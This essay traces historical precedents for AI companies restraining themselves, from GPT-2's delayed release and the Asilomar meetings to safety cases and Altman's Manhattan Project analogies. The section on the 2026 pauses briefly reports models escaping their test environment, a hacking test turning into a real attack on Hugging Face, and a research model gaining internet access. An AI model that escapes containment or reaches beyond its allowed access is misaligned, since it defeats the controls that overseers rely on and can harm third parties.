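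A year before OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model in 2019, OpenAI staff helped write a report on the malicious use of AI, which recommended learning from computer security. The delayed release and the private sharing with selected researchers also resemble responsible disclosure. However, OpenAI had already said in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published. The security precedent probably influenced how OpenAI withheld the model more than whether it did.

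The comparison is also imperfect because a software company can repair a flaw during the delay, but nobody could issue a repair that stopped readers from believing fake text. At best, the delay gave researchers time to study the model and build tools to detect its output. Like Szilard, OpenAI could control only its own publications, so the delay didn't stop others from catching up. In August 2019, two young researchers released their own model, the same size as the full GPT-2, three months before OpenAI released the full version.

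Commercial motives are enough to explain why a company with a valuable product keeps the details secret, so OpenAI's later secrecy needed no historical precedent. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 as a paid service, which made misuse easier to police and also brought in money. In 2023 it withheld the size and design of GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety.

### Two meetings at Asilomar

People who want AI companies to restrain themselves often cite a meeting of biologists in 1975. Scientists had learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment, one of which would add genes from animal viruses to bacteria. About 150 people, mostly scientists, met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre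 on the Californian coast, to decide what to do next.

Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume under precautions that matched its estimated danger, and that a few experiments should still wait. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much American biology, turned their recommendations into rules for its grantees. The rules set out four levels of physical containment, which later influenced the biosafety levels. Anthropic's AI safety levels can therefore be traced partly to Asilomar, though the company cited only the biosafety levels.

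In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of new technology, invited AI researchers and company leaders to the same conference centre. They produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants in the final vote. One was that AI developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind were among the signatories.

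The two meetings took place at the same location but had little else in common. The biologists had stopped specific experiments before they met, so anyone could ask whether a laboratory was complying. The AI principles did not require anyone to stop anything, and a company could sign the principle against cutting corners, release a model early and honestly believe it had complied. No funder enforced the principles either, and the leading AI companies could raise private money, whereas the biologists had depended on public grants.

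In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles and gave human cloning and some genetic research as examples of technologies that society had paused. Thousands of people signed it, but no leading company announced a pause in response.

### The pauses of 2026

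Companies began to pause some of their work in 2026, but their explanations drew little on Asilomar. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was about to release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its safety framework required.

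Eleven days later OpenAI announced a broader slowdown. It had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its newest models for two weeks. Liu (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that some of the work had resumed by then, but the largest planned run was still on hold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributes the urgency to the evidence about Astra and to an incident in July, when a test of a model's hacking skills turned into a real attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Heath (2026) also links the pause to a model's escape from its test environment in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

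These reasons are recent and specific, and they would have justified a pause without a historical analogy. If a precedent mattered, it did so indirectly, through OpenAI's framework, which had already defined a danger level that called for stronger precautions. Anthropic had taken the same idea partly from biosafety.

The pause also had drawbacks for OpenAI. It estimated that its new monitoring would need about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Liu notes that investors were already disappointed with OpenAI's growth, because its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion while Anthropic's was more than $11.5 billion. Some sceptics wondered whether the pause was marketing, or a cover for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily tell, because only OpenAI's staff can see what it is training. This is the most important difference from 1975, when a biologist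 could see from a colleague's papers whether the colleague was doing a forbidden experiment.

In September Sam Altman came closer to the idea behind the 1974 moratorium. Bloomberg reported that he had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies (cited in Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). No joint pause followed. OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, this time because a research model had gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*).

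OpenAI did name a precedent during that second pause. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers write structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before they continue a major training run. It takes the idea of a "safety case" from other industries and mentions aviation and nuclear power. The paper came too late to have caused the August pause, but it could shape how OpenAI decides whether to resume training after future pauses.

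Safety cases have a longer record than AI Safety Levels, but OpenAI's version leaves out an important part of the older practice, a regulator's approval. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 people. A regulator has to accept the operator's case before the platform can start work. OpenAI writes its own safety cases and decides for itself whether they are good enough. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for a nuclear plant, because each new level of AI ability brings surprises.

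Anthropic has moved in the same direction. It said in 2024 that safety cases had inspired part of its revised policy, and the "strong arguments" it now recommends are close to safety cases. It has largely replaced a model borrowed from laboratories, which follow a list of precautions, with another borrowed model, in which the operator must prove its case. The newer model suits a technology whose dangers nobody can list in advance, but it depends even more on independent review of the argument.

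Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up. Unlike the biologists' moratorium, this pause lets the company continue its research. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that halting AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants companies to slow down instead, and proposes laws that would set the pace for all of them. The race frame therefore still limits the restraint he argues for.

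### A Manhattan Project as a sales pitch

Altman has used nuclear comparisons for very different purposes. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, he asked Elon Musk in an email whether his start-up fund, Y Combinator, should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". He thought that nobody could stop the development of AI and that someone other than Google should develop it first. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

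Sam Altman's 2015 email to Elon Musk proposing a "Manhattan Project for AI" is some of the best evidence that a famous precedent influenced an AI company. Altman wrote it privately, seven months before they announced OpenAI. Like the Manhattan Project, his plan would gather many of the best researchers in one place, but he suggested a non-profit that would hold the technology for the world, with no army or government secrecy. His wish to beat Google also explains the plan without the analogy. He was trying to interest a rich backer, and the comparison may have been a quick way to describe the size of his ambition.

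Two years later, Altman used the Manhattan Project analogy to describe a threat, warning intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project". One of the officials came to see the warning as a sales pitch. Transformer, which relays the New Yorker's account, gives no response from Altman. China's AI plan, published in July of that year, described no such project, though Altman might have had other sources or sincerely misread China's intentions.

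OpenAI turned to private money instead, creating a for-profit arm in 2019 and taking $1 billion from Microsoft. If Altman had believed that a Chinese crash programme was under way, he would have had good reason to seek money wherever he could find it. But he had the same reason because of the huge cost of computing power, so we can't tell from OpenAI's later behaviour whether he believed his own warning.

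By 2023, Sam Altman and his colleagues at OpenAI were publicly citing the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. His choice of analogy had changed with his audience. He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI to an investor, warned intelligence officials about a rival's Manhattan Project, and suggested international inspections to people worried about superintelligence. That pattern suggests that he used the analogies mostly to persuade. A kinder explanation is that his views changed as AI improved, since inspectors would have had very little to examine in 2015.

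### Reading about the bomb

Many people at AI companies know the history of the Manhattan Project well. In 2023 Charlie Warzel wrote in The Atlantic that Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* had become something like a sacred text for AI researchers who fear what they are building. The same year, OpenAI's Sam Altman paraphrased Robert Oppenheimer to a New York Times reporter: "Technology happens because it is possible."

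Tallarita searched Rhodes's book for why the physicists kept working on something they knew could be catastrophic. Some thought the bomb was inevitable, because scientists can't choose to discover only harmless things. Others feared that the enemy would build it first. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls warned the British government that the bomb would probably kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it. They still recommended developing it, since only a similar weapon could deter a German one. James Chadwick, who later led the British scientists on the Manhattan Project, decided in 1941 that some country was bound to build a bomb, and he began taking sleeping pills, which he was still taking 28 years later.

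AI developers give similar reasons today, but they did not necessarily learn them from Rhodes. Tallarita explains the similarity by noting that some of the underlying pressures are the same. Anyone who fears a rival and believes a technology is inevitable can work out the argument for building it first without reading about 1940. People who already worry about dangerous technology are also more likely to read a long book about the bomb, so their worries may have led them to the book rather than come from it.

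The book can also support nearly any course of action. A reader could learn from Szilard to keep research secret, from Niels Bohr to seek international control, from Joseph Rotblat to resign, or from Leslie Groves to build faster. To find out whether the book changed anyone's behaviour, researchers would need to compare readers with similar colleagues who had not read it. If half of a company's staff have read Rhodes, and so have half of those who resign over safety, then having read him does not help predict who will resign. A dated memo in which someone cited a particular episode and then changed a plan would be much better evidence.

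Tallarita is a small example of how reading about a danger can have little effect on a person's decisions. He read Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of superintelligence in 2015 and has warned his friends about AI since then, but he admits that the possibility of an AI catastrophe "has not affected my life choices in any meaningful way".
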